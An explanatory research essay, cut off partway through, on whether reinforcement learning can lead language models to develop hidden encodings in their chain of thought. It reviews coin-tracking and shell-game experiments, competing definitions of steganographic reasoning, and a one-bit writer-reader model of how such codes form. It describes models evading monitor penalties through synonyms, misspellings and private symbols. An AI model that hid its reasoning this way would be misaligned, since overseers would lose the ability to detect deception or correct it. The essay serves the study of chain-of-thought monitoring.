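# Can training discover hidden encodings in a model's reasoning when no series of small improvements leads to them?

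## What is a learned hidden encoding, and what would a gradual path to one look like?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. The model can read it back and use it as it continues. The people who run the model can read it too, which gives them a chance to notice cheating or deception before it does harm. A learned hidden encoding is a convention, which nobody taught the model, for recording information in this text in a form that the model can use but its overseers miss. It is unclear whether training can find such a convention, because a model benefits from a code only if it both writes the code and can read it.

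*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, by Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), includes a task about tracking a coin. The prompt gives the side the coin starts on and then, for each flip in a series, only whether the coin landed on the same side as before or on the other one. The model has to name the final side. Ordinarily it writes something like "Flip 1: tails. Flip 2: tails. Flip 3: heads", and works out each flip from the previous entry. Now suppose a program searches the text for "heads" and "tails" and lowers the model's reward whenever it finds them. The model still has to keep track of the coin, but another pair of marks would work just as well, provided the model used them consistently.

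The program in this example is a monitor. A monitor can be as crude as a word filter or as capable as a second language model that reads the whole chain of thought and flags or penalises what it finds there. Skaf and colleagues combined the two pressures in one reward,

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ depends on the final answer and $p_{\text{CoT}}$ is the penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. The task term is an outcome-only reward: it contains nothing for correct intermediate steps. A model could escape the penalty by writing no working at all, but it would then have to answer without scratch paper.

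### Written state and silent computation

A code matters only if the model uses it. Text is load-bearing when the model relies on its specific words to reach the answer, so that changing the words changes the answer. "Flip 2: tails" may well be load-bearing, while "let me think about this carefully" probably is not. Skaf and colleagues tested for this by forcing the model's trace to begin with a fixed symbol, regardless of how the coin landed, and checking whether the answers got worse.

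Such a test is necessary because a model can also compute without writing anything down. It produces each new word through a forward pass, a single run of the text so far through the layers of the network, and those layers can do a good deal of calculation. Skaf and colleagues call this internalised reasoning when the model uses the forward passes during its chain of thought to work on the problem but the choice of words carries no information. A row of full stops could then do the same job. To guard against this, *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) counted hidden reasoning as a success only on problems that the same model failed both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops.

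Coin-tracking is a weak test for a hidden encoding because it only requires working out whether the number of turns is odd or even. As Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, a transformer (the standard design of language model) can compute such sums in parallel without writing the intermediate states. A correct answer after a trace with no "heads" or "tails" in it therefore does not establish that the model found a code, since it may have stopped needing to write the states at all. Their harder alternative is a shell game in which a ball sits under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a fixed transformer can track the ball without writing only for a bounded number of moves, and beyond that it must write the position down. This argument concerns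 long sequences, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle what a model can do over ten moves without writing.

### Three ways of writing information where readers miss it

Three behaviours have similar names, but an example with one coin can show how they differ. Suppose the coin starts tails up, and someone turns it over, leaves it, turns it over and turns it over again. The correct record of the coin after each step is heads, heads, tails, heads.

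Encoded reasoning is reasoning in a form that a reader cannot follow, with no attempt to make it look innocent. In one scheme that Schulz and colleagues tested, "disclaim" stands for 0 and "overshadow" for 1. With heads as 1, the model would write "overshadow overshadow disclaim overshadow", working out each word from the previous word and the next flip. The line is unreadable without the key and clearly isn't ordinary prose.

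Steganographic messaging hides information that the model has already been given. Here the prompt would contain the finished list "heads, heads, tails, heads" and an unrelated question about the speed of a train. The model would answer the question and encode the list in the spacing between words, with a double space for heads and a single space for tails. The answer about the train is the cover text, and the only hidden work is copying the list.

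Steganographic reasoning carries out the computation itself inside a text that appears to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues used a packing problem in which the model tries several random selections of items and keeps the best one that is not too heavy. The model can record the state of the coin by whether it includes item A in each selection, for example by including it in the first, second and fourth but not the third. It has no finished list to copy, so to fill in the third selection it has to look back at item A in the second, apply the third flip and write down the result, while still producing a plausible packing exercise.

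Using a code takes two skills: encoding information into text and decoding it. In messaging, two models, or a model and a program, can split these tasks. In a chain of thought, one model has to do both, alternating between them at every step. Karpov instead divides steganographic reasoning into computing the hidden result and embedding it in a cover text. Either way, steganographic reasoning requires more of a model than copying does, and Schulz and colleagues found a large difference in how readily models learn the two.

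### What counts as steganographic

Authors disagree on what counts as steganographic. Skaf and colleagues call a trace steganographic to a given monitor if that monitor fails to detect the reasoning and the model relies on the text to reach its answer. On this definition, "Flip 1: R, Flip 2: L" qualifies when the monitor only filters for a few forbidden strings, although a person who knew the task would probably understand it in seconds. Skaf and colleagues accept that a better monitor may detect reasoning that another misses.

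Schulz and colleagues require steganography to have an innocent-looking cover, so they class the same coin traces as encoded reasoning. Karpov similarly requires that the act of hiding itself be hidden. He classes the work of Skaf and colleagues as "ciphered reasoning", in which symbols have shifted meanings that questioning could uncover. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, contains a plea to stop using "steganography" for models that merely drift into odd or compressed language.

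The meaning of "encoded reasoning" has also changed. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) took the term from earlier work and used it for intermediate steps that a model hides by steganography. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) later used it for both steganography and drifting language. Schulz and colleagues now use "steganographic reasoning" for something close to the 2023 meaning.

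*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes defining hidden encodings by their effects, starting from the gap in usable information between a reader who can decode the text and one who cannot. Classical definitions compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent ones, but nobody has such a distribution for a language model's reasoning.

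This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects what an experiment can show. A code that only has to avoid the words on a list can use almost any unusual symbol. Far fewer codes can pass as an answer about trains, and the model must find one while also answering the question. A training run that produces the letters R and L is good evidence that training can find a private notation, but much weaker evidence that it can find a disguised one. The narrower usage separates these two claims.

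### How training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on worked examples. Given a problem $x$ and a text $y^*$ that somebody has supplied, it adjusts the network's weights to make each successive word of $y^*$ more probable, by reducing

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns. It makes no difference whether the model would ever have written $y^*$ unprompted.

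Roger and Greenblatt taught a code this way. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a user's birth year and a remark about liking or disliking the president elected when the user was a certain age. The model could infer the user's politics from these and give a flattering answer, but only by first working out which election it was. They assigned a different opening sentence to each of 18 possible election years and trained the model on 2,000 demonstrations. The model learned to pick the sentence that matched the year and use it to choose an answer, though in two of the six runs it failed to use the code accurately. It did better than models trained to answer directly. Models trained to open with a random sentence from the same set did not improve in this way, so the gain came from the information in the sentence. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a code, but not whether it would have found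 one itself, because the demonstrations contained the whole codebook.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning has no such examples to work from. The model writes a batch of $N$ texts $y_1, \dots, y_N$, each receives a reward $R_i$, and the weights move in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the change in weights that would make text $y_i$ more probable. The baseline $b$ is typically something like the average reward, so texts that scored above it become more likely and texts that scored below it become less likely. Skaf and colleagues used PPO, and Schulz and colleagues used GRPO, which are both refinements of this rule.

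The sum runs only over texts that the model wrote, so a code that never appears in a batch contributes nothing to it, however useful the code would be. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, which is known as the exploration problem. If a useful trace has a probability of one in a million and each batch holds 256 texts, the chance of seeing it at least once in a thousand batches is about 23 per cent. If the probability is one in a thousand, the trace appears about once every four batches.

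The restriction is slightly weaker than it sounds. All texts depend on the same weights, so making one trace more likely also makes similar traces more likely. Probabilities must also sum to one, so a penalty that lowers the probability of "heads" raises the probability of the alternatives. If "heads" had 98 per cent of the probability at some position and lost all of it, and the alternatives gained in proportion to their existing probabilities, each would become fifty times more likely. That helps a word that had one chance in a thousand, but a mark that had one chance in a billion would still almost never appear.

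For the same reason, a failure under reinforcement learning is hard to interpret on its own. As Schulz and colleagues note, the model may be incapable of the behaviour or may never have come across it. Supervised fine-tuning removes the need for discovery, so if the model then learns the behaviour, discovery was at least part of the obstacle.

### From a synonym to an arbitrary symbol

A gradual path is a sequence of small changes that leads from ordinary text to a working encoding, with each change raising the reward. Reinforcement learning can follow such a path. Without one, training may reach a plateau, where the reward barely changes until the model happens to produce an encoding that works.

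The clearest gradual path to a hidden encoding is through synonyms. Coin collectors call the heads side the obverse. Suppose the model learned this word in its original training and happens to write "Flip 1: obverse". It can already interpret the word, so it continues correctly, gives the right answer and avoids the penalty. The trace scores above the baseline the first time it appears, so the next update makes "obverse" more likely. This requires only a small change to the encoder and none to the decoder.

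Now suppose the model writes "Flip 1: Q". Nothing in its earlier training connects Q with one side of a coin, so at the second flip it can only guess which side the coin was on, unless it has kept track internally. For Q to be useful, the model must tend to write it for one side and not the other, and must also treat it as that side when reading it back. The writing habit (the encoder) and the reading habit (the decoder) have to develop together until they share a convention, which is called co-adaptation. There is a gradual path to Q only if half-formed versions of the convention already earn slightly more reward than having no convention.

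It can be hard to tell a synonym from an arbitrary symbol. In the first report of the coin experiments, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (McCarthy, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025), some runs ended up with the letters S and D in place of the forbidden words. A commenter suggested that these might just stand for "same" and "different", the words used in the task to describe each flip. If so, the letters were abbreviations that the model could read from the start, and no new convention had to form.

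### Early statements of the worry

Ray (2022), in the forum post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, gave an early account of how hidden encodings might arise without anyone intending them or trying to deceive. Word choice, punctuation and sentence order can vary without changing a text's apparent meaning, and Ray called this freedom the "null space" of language. His example was a system whose first step has access to a hint that later steps lack. The system generates many chains of reasoning and is trained on the successful ones, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. At first the variations in phrasing are noise. Eventually some of them happen to correlate with both the hint and success, and training amplifies them.

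One commenter replied by asking why training would reward hiding over openness, since a model that knows a relevant fact could simply state it. A penalty on open statements, like the one in the coin task, provides a reason. Another commenter pointed out that the penalty for drifting applies to any change in the model's habits, including a new preference between two phrasings that people regard as equivalent. Ray answered that such changes would still incur the smallest penalty where the original model was already undecided. However, a phrasing that correlates with the hint improves the answer only if later steps already respond to that phrasing in the right way, and Ray did not explain how they would come to do so.

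A year later, Roger and Greenblatt took up this worry and traced the incentive to ordinary training, which rewards correct answers but sometimes penalises the steps that lead to them for being too long or not what the user expected. They thought encoded reasoning might be very hard to learn, because it hardly ever occurs in the text that models first train on. But they noted that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that is rare in the human record, as it did with AlphaGo, the Go program that came to play better than the humans whose games it had learned from. They concluded that models might learn steganography "if they are able to explore their way into it".

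## Why might a model never start writing a code that it cannot yet read?

In 2025 Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, gave a reason to think that this exploration would be hard. In *Fabien's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, he argued that a model has no incentive to encode a new structure before it can decode it, or to decode the structure before it encodes it.

In the coin task, a model that writes Q for heads but ignores the letter when reading it back answers no better than one that writes Q at random. If the model instead reads every Q as heads but writes the letter at random, reading it hurts as often as it helps. Traces with only one of these habits score at about the baseline on average, so policy-gradient updates push in no consistent direction, even though either habit would raise the score as soon as the model had the other.

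"No incentive" is strictly true only if the other habit is completely absent, and in a large network it may not be. A forum commenter had earlier sketched how a code could begin by accident. In the example, people rate a chatbot's answers and prefer ones that are short and correct. The model is asked for 42 × 42 and is undecided between two numbers. By chance, writing the word "a" earlier in its reply makes it slightly more likely to choose the lower number, and writing "an" makes the higher one slightly more likely. It writes "a", chooses the lower number and happens to be right, so training makes both choices more likely. Later the model might use commas to distinguish between four candidates instead of two, and so on.

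In this story, unlike in Ray's account, the later steps respond to the phrasing from the start. But one lucky answer isn't enough to establish a code, because the higher number may be right on the next problem. The reward will then undo the link, unless the choice between "a" and "an" already carries some information about which number is correct. The story therefore needs two weak coincidences together, one in the writing and one in the reading. Roger's claim seems most defensible if it means that the initial incentive is tiny, and working out how tiny takes a formal model.

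The argument also does little to rule out euphemisms. One participant in the thread expected a model trained against a weak monitor to reword its plans, for instance by describing poisoning another model's training data as checking the data's quality. Roger agreed that euphemism might be the best general strategy, but he thought it fairly weak because a reader should still be able to roughly follow the reasoning. Switching between languages and leaving out small words are similar cases because, like "obverse", they take almost no extra effort to decode.

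### How little reinforcement learning teaches

Roger supported the argument by estimating how little reinforcement learning teaches a model. Another participant had guessed that, for the same amount of computing, it teaches about 100 times less than supervised learning, which here includes the initial training on existing text. Roger thought the factor was closer to 10,000, based on two stages of training at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. He thought nobody could compress DeepSeek-V3, the model produced by the initial training, much below 10 gigabytes. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model called R1-Zero, and Roger estimated that about one megabyte of transcripts would capture what this stage added. He assumed that each stage used roughly $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, so the ratio of the two sizes gives the factor of 10,000.

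The other participant doubted that this was the right comparison. A megabyte of transcripts may be enough to teach a finished behaviour to a model that already has most of the necessary skills. We can learn from that how far reinforcement learning moved the model in this case, but not how far it could move a model if the reward required something less familiar.

Later work does support the general claim that reinforcement learning conveys little information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit per attempt. One of their training runs used 7,500 maths word problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, so its rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes.

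The changes to the model could be smaller still. When Morris and colleagues allowed training to adjust only 13 numbers in a model with about seven billion, reinforcement learning raised its score on these problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as longer answers. They tested only maths, and the initial training data for the Qwen models that did so well may have included similar problems.

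*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the benefit of reinforcement learning came from relatively few tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time), and that the original model's uncertainty predicted where they would fall. If this holds beyond the tasks in that paper, reinforcement learning mostly chooses between continuations that the model already had a fair chance of producing. When the model is about to write "heads", those might include "obverse" but probably not "Q".

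Even so, a small code takes little information to specify. Picking one symbol for heads and another for tails from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 33 bits, which a few dozen informative rewards could in principle provide. Q is hard to discover because the early rewards carry almost no information about it. Roger's figure is a better argument against a model inventing a new language that would have to express thousands of ideas and the relations between them.

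### Learning in sequence

Co-adaptation also takes time, because the habits of writing and reading the code have to adjust to each other. By running many copies of a model at once, a company can collect more traces for each update and estimate the next small change more accurately. But all of those copies write with the same weights, so the model can't start adapting its reading to the changed writing until the next batch. Roger therefore expected the number of successive updates to matter a great deal. He doubted that companies would soon raise that number far above what DeepSeek had used for R1, because long chains of thought take a long time to generate. He called this argument hand-wavy and said it might be wrong.

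One reply was that the same weights do the writing and the reading. Nothing in the training makes the two skills diverge, so they can develop together, and a single update can change both. This is an advantage over two separate models, which would each have to adapt to the other's changes. It is less clear that sharing weights gets a code started. A network might store a link between Q and heads in a form that works for both writing and reading, but at first the reward does not favor linking Q with heads over linking it with tails.

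Shared weights could still help the model settle on a convention. The LessWrong post *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* compares a writer and reader without a shared key to people who must coordinate without talking. Each looks for the option the other is most likely to choose, called a focal point. Two runs of the same model should be unusually good at this. However, a monitor built from a copy of that model should be good at it too, so a code that begins at a focal point may be readable to the monitor from the start.

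Roger also wrote that researchers had struggled to make even simple steganography appear in the reinforcement-learning setups that gave models the most reason to use it. This argument is now much weaker. Later that year, Skaf and colleagues reported three settings in which models' reasoning relied on encodings, and in 2026 Schulz and colleagues found that a model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred updates.

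But neither result refutes the chicken-and-egg argument. Some of the replacements that emerged in the coin task may have been abbreviations that the model could already read. In the runs that Schulz and colleagues used for these comparisons, the prompt explained the code. When they let a model design its own code, they gave the model's description of it to the copy that did the decoding. In both of Schulz and colleagues' setups, the model reading the code had a plain-language explanation of it, so no convention had to develop from meaningless symbols.

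### Roger's experiment with rare encodings

Roger had opened the thread with an experiment on a different part of the problem, which tested whether models could learn to speak in a code that is very rare on the internet. One such code replaces each letter with a randomly chosen name, so "cat" might become "Maria Tom Ines".

He fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3-8B and some medium-sized internal Anthropic models. The training set held 80,000 sequences of about 50 tokens each, and the models went through it 40 times, or 160 million tokens in total. All of the text was encoded, with no translations.

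The models learned the code poorly and remained relatively bad at predicting the next token. Even after they were trained on encoded questions followed by encoded answers, their own answers were mostly gibberish once decoded. They did not have this trouble with codes common online, such as base64 (which represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols) or ciphers that shuffle the alphabet. Adding pairs of encoded and plain text to the training made the rare codes easier. Roger concluded that people overestimate how well language models speak in code, because they usually test codes the models have already seen, probably with some translations alongside.

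Roger supplied millions of tokens of correctly encoded text, and the models still failed to connect it properly with what they knew. Reinforcement learning seems likely to do worse, because the model would also have to produce the encoded text itself.

But the experiment was harder in one respect than the usual chain-of-thought case, where a plain question before the code and a plain answer after it give the model clues about what the code means. The coded opening sentences in Roger and Greenblatt's earlier experiment came with clues of this kind, and most of those runs succeeded.

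A participant in the thread similarly suggested that reinforcement learning might be more like the training with translations. Roger thought it was only somewhat more like that training, because a model that gradually moves away from English has no reason to write the same thought twice, once in each language. He accepted that the model might start a text in English and finish it in the new language, and that this could help a lot, but he still expected such learning to be hard.

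The most relevant success Roger knew of was unsupervised translation, in which programs learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text. Researchers have usually tried this with human languages, where translating word by word gives a good first approximation. A drifting chain of thought might keep that advantage for a while, since most of its words would stay the same from one stage to the next. His doubt was about codes so much more efficient than English that no word-by-word translation exists.

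Roger also warned readers against relying too much on the experiment. He had not run it carefully, had abandoned the larger project it belonged to, and asked others to replicate it. The result puzzled him. Commenters suggested that the names forced the models to spell everything out letter by letter, which is known to be harder for them than working with ordinary tokens. But Roger had also tried putting spaces between ordinary letters and between base64 characters. The models found those texts much easier, even though they break into tokens just as awkwardly, and he wrote that he might have done something wrong.

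The result is harder to interpret because Roger trained the models on several codes at once, with a label at the start of each text to show which code it used. He did this to stop the models from taking a shortcut, in which they would change how they represent each name internally so that "Maria" behaved like the letter c. He agreed that training on one code alone would have been a good check, and said he would be very surprised if a model failed to find the shortcut when it was the best strategy. The failure may therefore come more from switching between codes, or from learning one while keeping other abilities intact, than from learning a single lookup table.

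This experiment is also in some tension with the argument about quantity. A key that assigns each of 26 letters a name from a list of a thousand contains only about 260 bits, yet the models still could not use it properly after seeing 160 million tokens. The size of the key can't have been the main obstacle, so counting bits is a poor way to judge which codes a model could learn.

### Would training find a more natural code?

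The main objection in the thread was that Roger had tested the wrong sort of code. He had deliberately chosen one that was unfamiliar to the models. The objector worried that some other code might be more natural for a language model than English, and that reinforcement learning would lead directly to it.

Roger accepted that his experiments could not rule this out. He thought they were evidence about the typical code, since the opposite result would have suggested that very easy codes might exist. They gave little evidence about how far the easiest codes differ from the typical one. He saw no strong reason to expect a brand-new code that models would find easy, and asked for an example.

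The objector speculated that a model might begin by switching languages from sentence to sentence, and then use metaphors or puns that draw on several languages. Eventually it might build words from pieces of different languages, chosen because they happen to evoke the right ideas in the model. Teams of polyglots might need hours to untangle the result.

The objector gave the example of some strange-looking text that a language model had written as a compressed message. Experiments in 2023 had shown that the example was less impressive than it looked. The model made its text incomprehensible only when asked to, and its encoding did not depend on whether the prompt mentioned that another copy of the model would read it. The model did not seem to be working out what a copy of itself could understand, although it could decode text that a person would struggle with.

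Roger said this had moderately convinced him that it was slightly more plausible than he had thought that models' reasoning would become hard for people to follow within two years. But he still expected the original model, and probably GPT-4o (one of OpenAI's leading models at the time), to understand it. Changes that take almost no effort to decode avoid the chicken-and-egg problem because the model can already read them. For the same reason, the version of the model from before the training, which the overseers still have, can probably read them too. Roger also thought that a little fine-tuning would probably turn a strong base model into a translator for unusual codes found somewhere on the internet. This was part of the background to his forecast that other models would still be able to follow nearly all ordinary reasoning traces.

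I think this is the most important point in the exchange, and the natural-code objection does not fully answer it.

A code that is easy to start using hides information poorly, at least at first. The best objection to this is that understanding the topic of a text is different from translating it faithfully, so a second model might follow the general meaning and miss the one nuance that mattered.

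The two sides come closest to agreement on the idea that simple codes could lead to complex ones. Roger himself suggested this as a possible way around the problem. A model that often improvises words gets practice reading them, and could then move on to words that neither its original version nor GPT-4o can read. He expected this to be slow, because reinforcement learning would have to improve the reading skill. Each stage would also have to bring more reward than the one before. If a monitor already misses the puns, the penalty doesn't push the model any further, although a stronger monitor or a reward for brevity might.

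### Guesses about computing power

The participants also tried to estimate how much reinforcement learning it would take for a model to learn a new language. One started from the roughly $10^{24}$ operations of a large initial training run, in which models do learn languages. Suppose reinforcement learning teaches 100 times less for the same computing, and only a tenth of what it teaches concerns new ways of thinking or speaking. Then the requirement is

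$$10^{24} \times 100 \times 10 = 10^{27}$$

operations, and this participant expected runs of that size within about a year. Putting Roger's factor of 10,000 into the same sum gives $10^{29}$. Roger did not do this calculation. He guessed, with a question mark, that the progression from improvised words to codes that other models can't read would take longer than the first run of $10^{28}$ operations.

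These numbers are guesswork. The starting figure covers everything a model learns in its initial training, not only languages. Nobody measured the one-tenth share, and the factor of 10,000 is based on two rough estimates of file size. The calculation is also for a whole language, so it puts no useful limit on a private notation for heads and tails.

Another participant argued that larger models learn from fewer examples. If so, experiments on a model with eight billion parameters would overstate how hard codes are for larger models to learn. Some indirect evidence supports this. Morris and colleagues found that larger models got most of the benefit of training by changing fewer numbers, though that doesn't measure how many examples they needed. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, their larger model learned to use a hidden trace and the smaller one did not, but again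 the prompt had explained the code.

### Which premises can researchers test?

The central premise is fairly easy to test. A researcher could use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to read Q as heads, without training it to write Q, and then apply reinforcement learning that penalises the usual words. If the inability to read Q was the obstacle, this model should adopt Q much sooner than one that skipped the fine-tuning. The researcher would need to measure how often each model writes Q before reinforcement learning starts, since learning to read a symbol might also make a model more likely to write it. Teaching a model only to write Q would test the other half of the argument.

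A similar comparison could test the claim about successive updates. With a million traces in total, one run could make 100 updates from 10,000 traces each, and another could make 10,000 updates from 100 traces each. If Roger is right, the second schedule should produce shared conventions more often, provided that the researcher tunes the size of the updates separately for each schedule.

Roger's fine-tuning result needs to be replicated with one code at a time. A commenter also proposed replacing whole tokens with other tokens, so the model would not have to spell out words letter by letter. Roger said it would shift his view of natural codes if someone found an encoding that is practically absent from the initial training data but that models learn easily without translations. One example would be enough, but if a search failed, a better code might still exist.

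The compute estimates are the hardest to check, because a direct test would require a training run of the size in dispute. Researchers could instead teach the same small code to models of several sizes and record how many updates each one needs. Extending that trend to an entire language would still involve a lot of guesswork.

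## What does a simple model of writer and reader show?

The smallest useful code carries one bit, such as which side a coin landed on. A mathematical model with only a writing habit and a reading habit can represent this case, and it shows how strong the incentive to start a code is when both are weak. The model is an illustration, so its time units and penalties don't correspond to those of any real training run.

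Suppose the coin lands heads half the time. The writer sees the coin and writes one of two meaningless marks, Q or Z. The reader sees only the mark and guesses the side. The writer chooses Q with probability $(1+a)/2$ when the coin is heads and $(1-a)/2$ when it is tails, so the strength $a$ is how much more often the writer chooses Q for heads than for tails. The reader guesses heads with probability $(1+b)/2$ after Q and $(1-b)/2$ after Z. Both strengths, $a$ and $b$, run from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no habit, and at −1 the habit is perfectly reliable but reversed, so Q stands for tails.

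The guess is correct if the writer and the reader both follow the convention that Q means heads, or if both break it. The chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1+a}{2}\cdot\frac{1+b}{2} + \frac{1-a}{2}\cdot\frac{1-b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ab}{2}$$

If either habit has strength 0, the reader does no better than chance, which is the chicken-and-egg argument in mathematical form. If both habits have strength 0.5, the reader succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time.

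The gradients show how much a small change in each habit would help:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial a} = \frac{b}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial b} = \frac{a}{2}$$

The writer's incentive to use the mark consistently depends on how well the reader already reads it, and vice versa. If the writer reliably uses Q for heads and the reader ignores the mark, training rewards the reader's random guesses when they agree with the mark, so the reader learns to use it. The verbal argument therefore applies fully only when the writer's choice of mark doesn't depend on the coin and the reader ignores the mark.

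### A saddle, not a peak

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0, both gradients vanish, so training that followed the exact gradients would never move. The success rate rises to 50.5 per cent if both strengths rise to 0.1, but drops to 49.5 per cent if one rises to 0.1 and the other falls to −0.1. This point is therefore a saddle, where the surface curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. Two directions lead up from it, one towards Q for heads and the other towards Q for tails.

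Training that starts slightly off the saddle does move. With exact gradients, the strengths change at the rates $da/dt = b/2$ and $db/dt = a/2$. If they start out equal, at $a_0$, then

$$a(t) = b(t) = a_0\,e^{t/2}$$

and they reach 1 after $2\ln(1/a_0)$ units of time. A strength of 0.1 takes about 5 units, and a strength of 0.001 takes about 14. Starting with a correlation 100 times weaker makes the wait only three times as long. Even if the writer starts at 0.001 and the reader at exactly 0, they need only about 15 units.

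Someone watching the rewards would miss most of this growth. If both habits start at a strength of 0.001, the success rate stays below 50.5 per cent for the first two-thirds of the time and climbs to 100 per cent in the last third, even though the habits strengthen at a constant percentage rate throughout.

### The cost of estimating a weak gradient

Reinforcement learning has to estimate these gradients from samples. Suppose the habits are near 0 and the baseline is the average reward of 1/2. Each trace then contributes +1/2 to the estimate of the reader's gradient if the guess agreed with the mark and was right, or disagreed with it and was wrong. Otherwise it contributes −1/2. The expected contribution is $a/2$, but the random error in an average of $N$ contributions is about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. The expected contribution is only as large as this error once $N$ reaches $1/a^2$.

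| Starting strength of both habits | Time to a full code with exact gradients | Traces needed for the signal to equal the random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

With 256 traces in a batch, a correlation of 0.001 produces a signal about 60 times smaller than the error. The noise will probably overwrite any faint link between Q and heads that the model started with.

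In this small case, a code still forms, because the noise also pushes $a$ and $b$ away from 0, and whenever it pushes them in the same direction, the gradients amplify the change. If each update covers a hundredth of a time unit and uses 256 traces, training that starts exactly on the saddle would typically need somewhat more than a thousand updates to reach a working code. Sampling noise would determine which code forms, with Q for heads and Q for tails equally likely.

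### When does a code pay better than plain text?

So far the writer has had no alternative to the code. In a chain of thought it could simply write "heads". Suppose that plain text always leads to the right answer but incurs a penalty $L$, and that the model uses the code with probability $s$. Its expected reward is

$$J = (1-s)(1-L) + s\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{ab}{2}\right)$$

Using the code more often raises this reward only if the code earns more than plain text does, which means

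$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{ab}{2} > 1-L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad ab > 1-2L$$

The gradients for the two habits are now $sb/2$ and $sa/2$. The factor $s$ appears because the model practices reading and writing the code only in traces that contain it. If one trace in a hundred uses the code, both habits improve a hundred times more slowly.

With a penalty of 0.3, plain text earns 0.7 and a meaningless mark earns 0.5, so the code earns more than plain text only once $ab$ exceeds 0.4. If the two habits are equally strong, the writer and reader must each follow the convention about 82 per cent of the time. Until then, using the code lowers reward, so training makes it rarer, which also removes the practice that would have improved it. This is a barrier rather than a plateau, because a half-formed code earns less than plain text instead of the same amount.

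The seriousness of the barrier depends on how quickly training drops a losing option. Under a standard rule called the replicator equation, an option's share changes in proportion to the product of that share and the difference between the option's reward and the average reward. With this rule, exact gradients and habits of strength 0.1, the code survives only if the model starts out using it in more than about 42 per cent of traces. With habits of strength 0.001, the threshold is about 91 per cent. A model that only occasionally writes Q by accident starts far below both thresholds.

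Plain gradient ascent on the score behind the choice (the number that the network converts into a probability) reduces an option more slowly as the option becomes rare. A code used in 1 per cent of traces, with habits of strength 0.1, would therefore eventually get enough practice to cross the threshold. This would take about 500 time units, compared with about 4 if every trace used the code. The calculation again assumes exact gradients. The barrier therefore does not always prevent discovery, but it can make discovery very slow.

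With a penalty of 0.6, plain text earns only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 available from guessing, so the model should give up plain text before the marks carry any information. Its accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 per cent while its reward rose. It would then be back at the saddle, where it could only increase its reward by learning the code. The stronger penalty removes the barrier, but the model would still have to cross the plateau.

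The dividing line is at $L = 0.5$ because there are two possibilities. With $k$ equally likely possibilities, a guess succeeds one time in $k$, so the penalty must exceed $1 - 1/k$ before guessing beats plain text. For a ball under one of five cups, the penalty must exceed 0.8. A model that stops writing plain text may also write nothing, since this gets the same reward as writing a meaningless mark.

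A similar threshold appears in *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024), where two agents choose actions by keeping estimates of each action's reward. They settled on communicating only if signalling and responding each brought a net gain to the agent doing it. In a chain of thought, one model gets the whole reward, so writing and reading need not each bring a net gain, but the code as a whole still has to bring more reward than the alternative.

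A synonym such as "obverse" faces neither obstacle, because $a$ and $b$ start near 1 and the synonym beats plain text at all but the smallest penalties. In this model, a penalty between 0 and 0.5 therefore favours synonyms and discourages arbitrary marks.

This fits some of the behaviour in *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*. In a logic task with invented words, one model evaded the monitor by misspelling "tumpus" as "tumpsus", which it could presumably still read. The researchers suggested that models trained against weak monitors may tend to first find solutions that rely on existing meanings. The one-bit model gives a reason to expect that order, but a few such runs can't show that this is the correct explanation.

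### What mathematicians have proved about signalling games

The one-bit model closely resembles a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how words could acquire meanings by convention. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, which has no meaning at the start. A receiver sees the signal and chooses an act, and both win if the act matches the state. Researchers have proved what happens in some of these games when both players learn by simple reinforcement.

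*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studies the game with two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and two signals, A and B. The sender has an urn for each state, starting with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one ball for each act. To choose, a player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and puts it back. Both players add another ball of the kind they drew after a win and change nothing after a loss.

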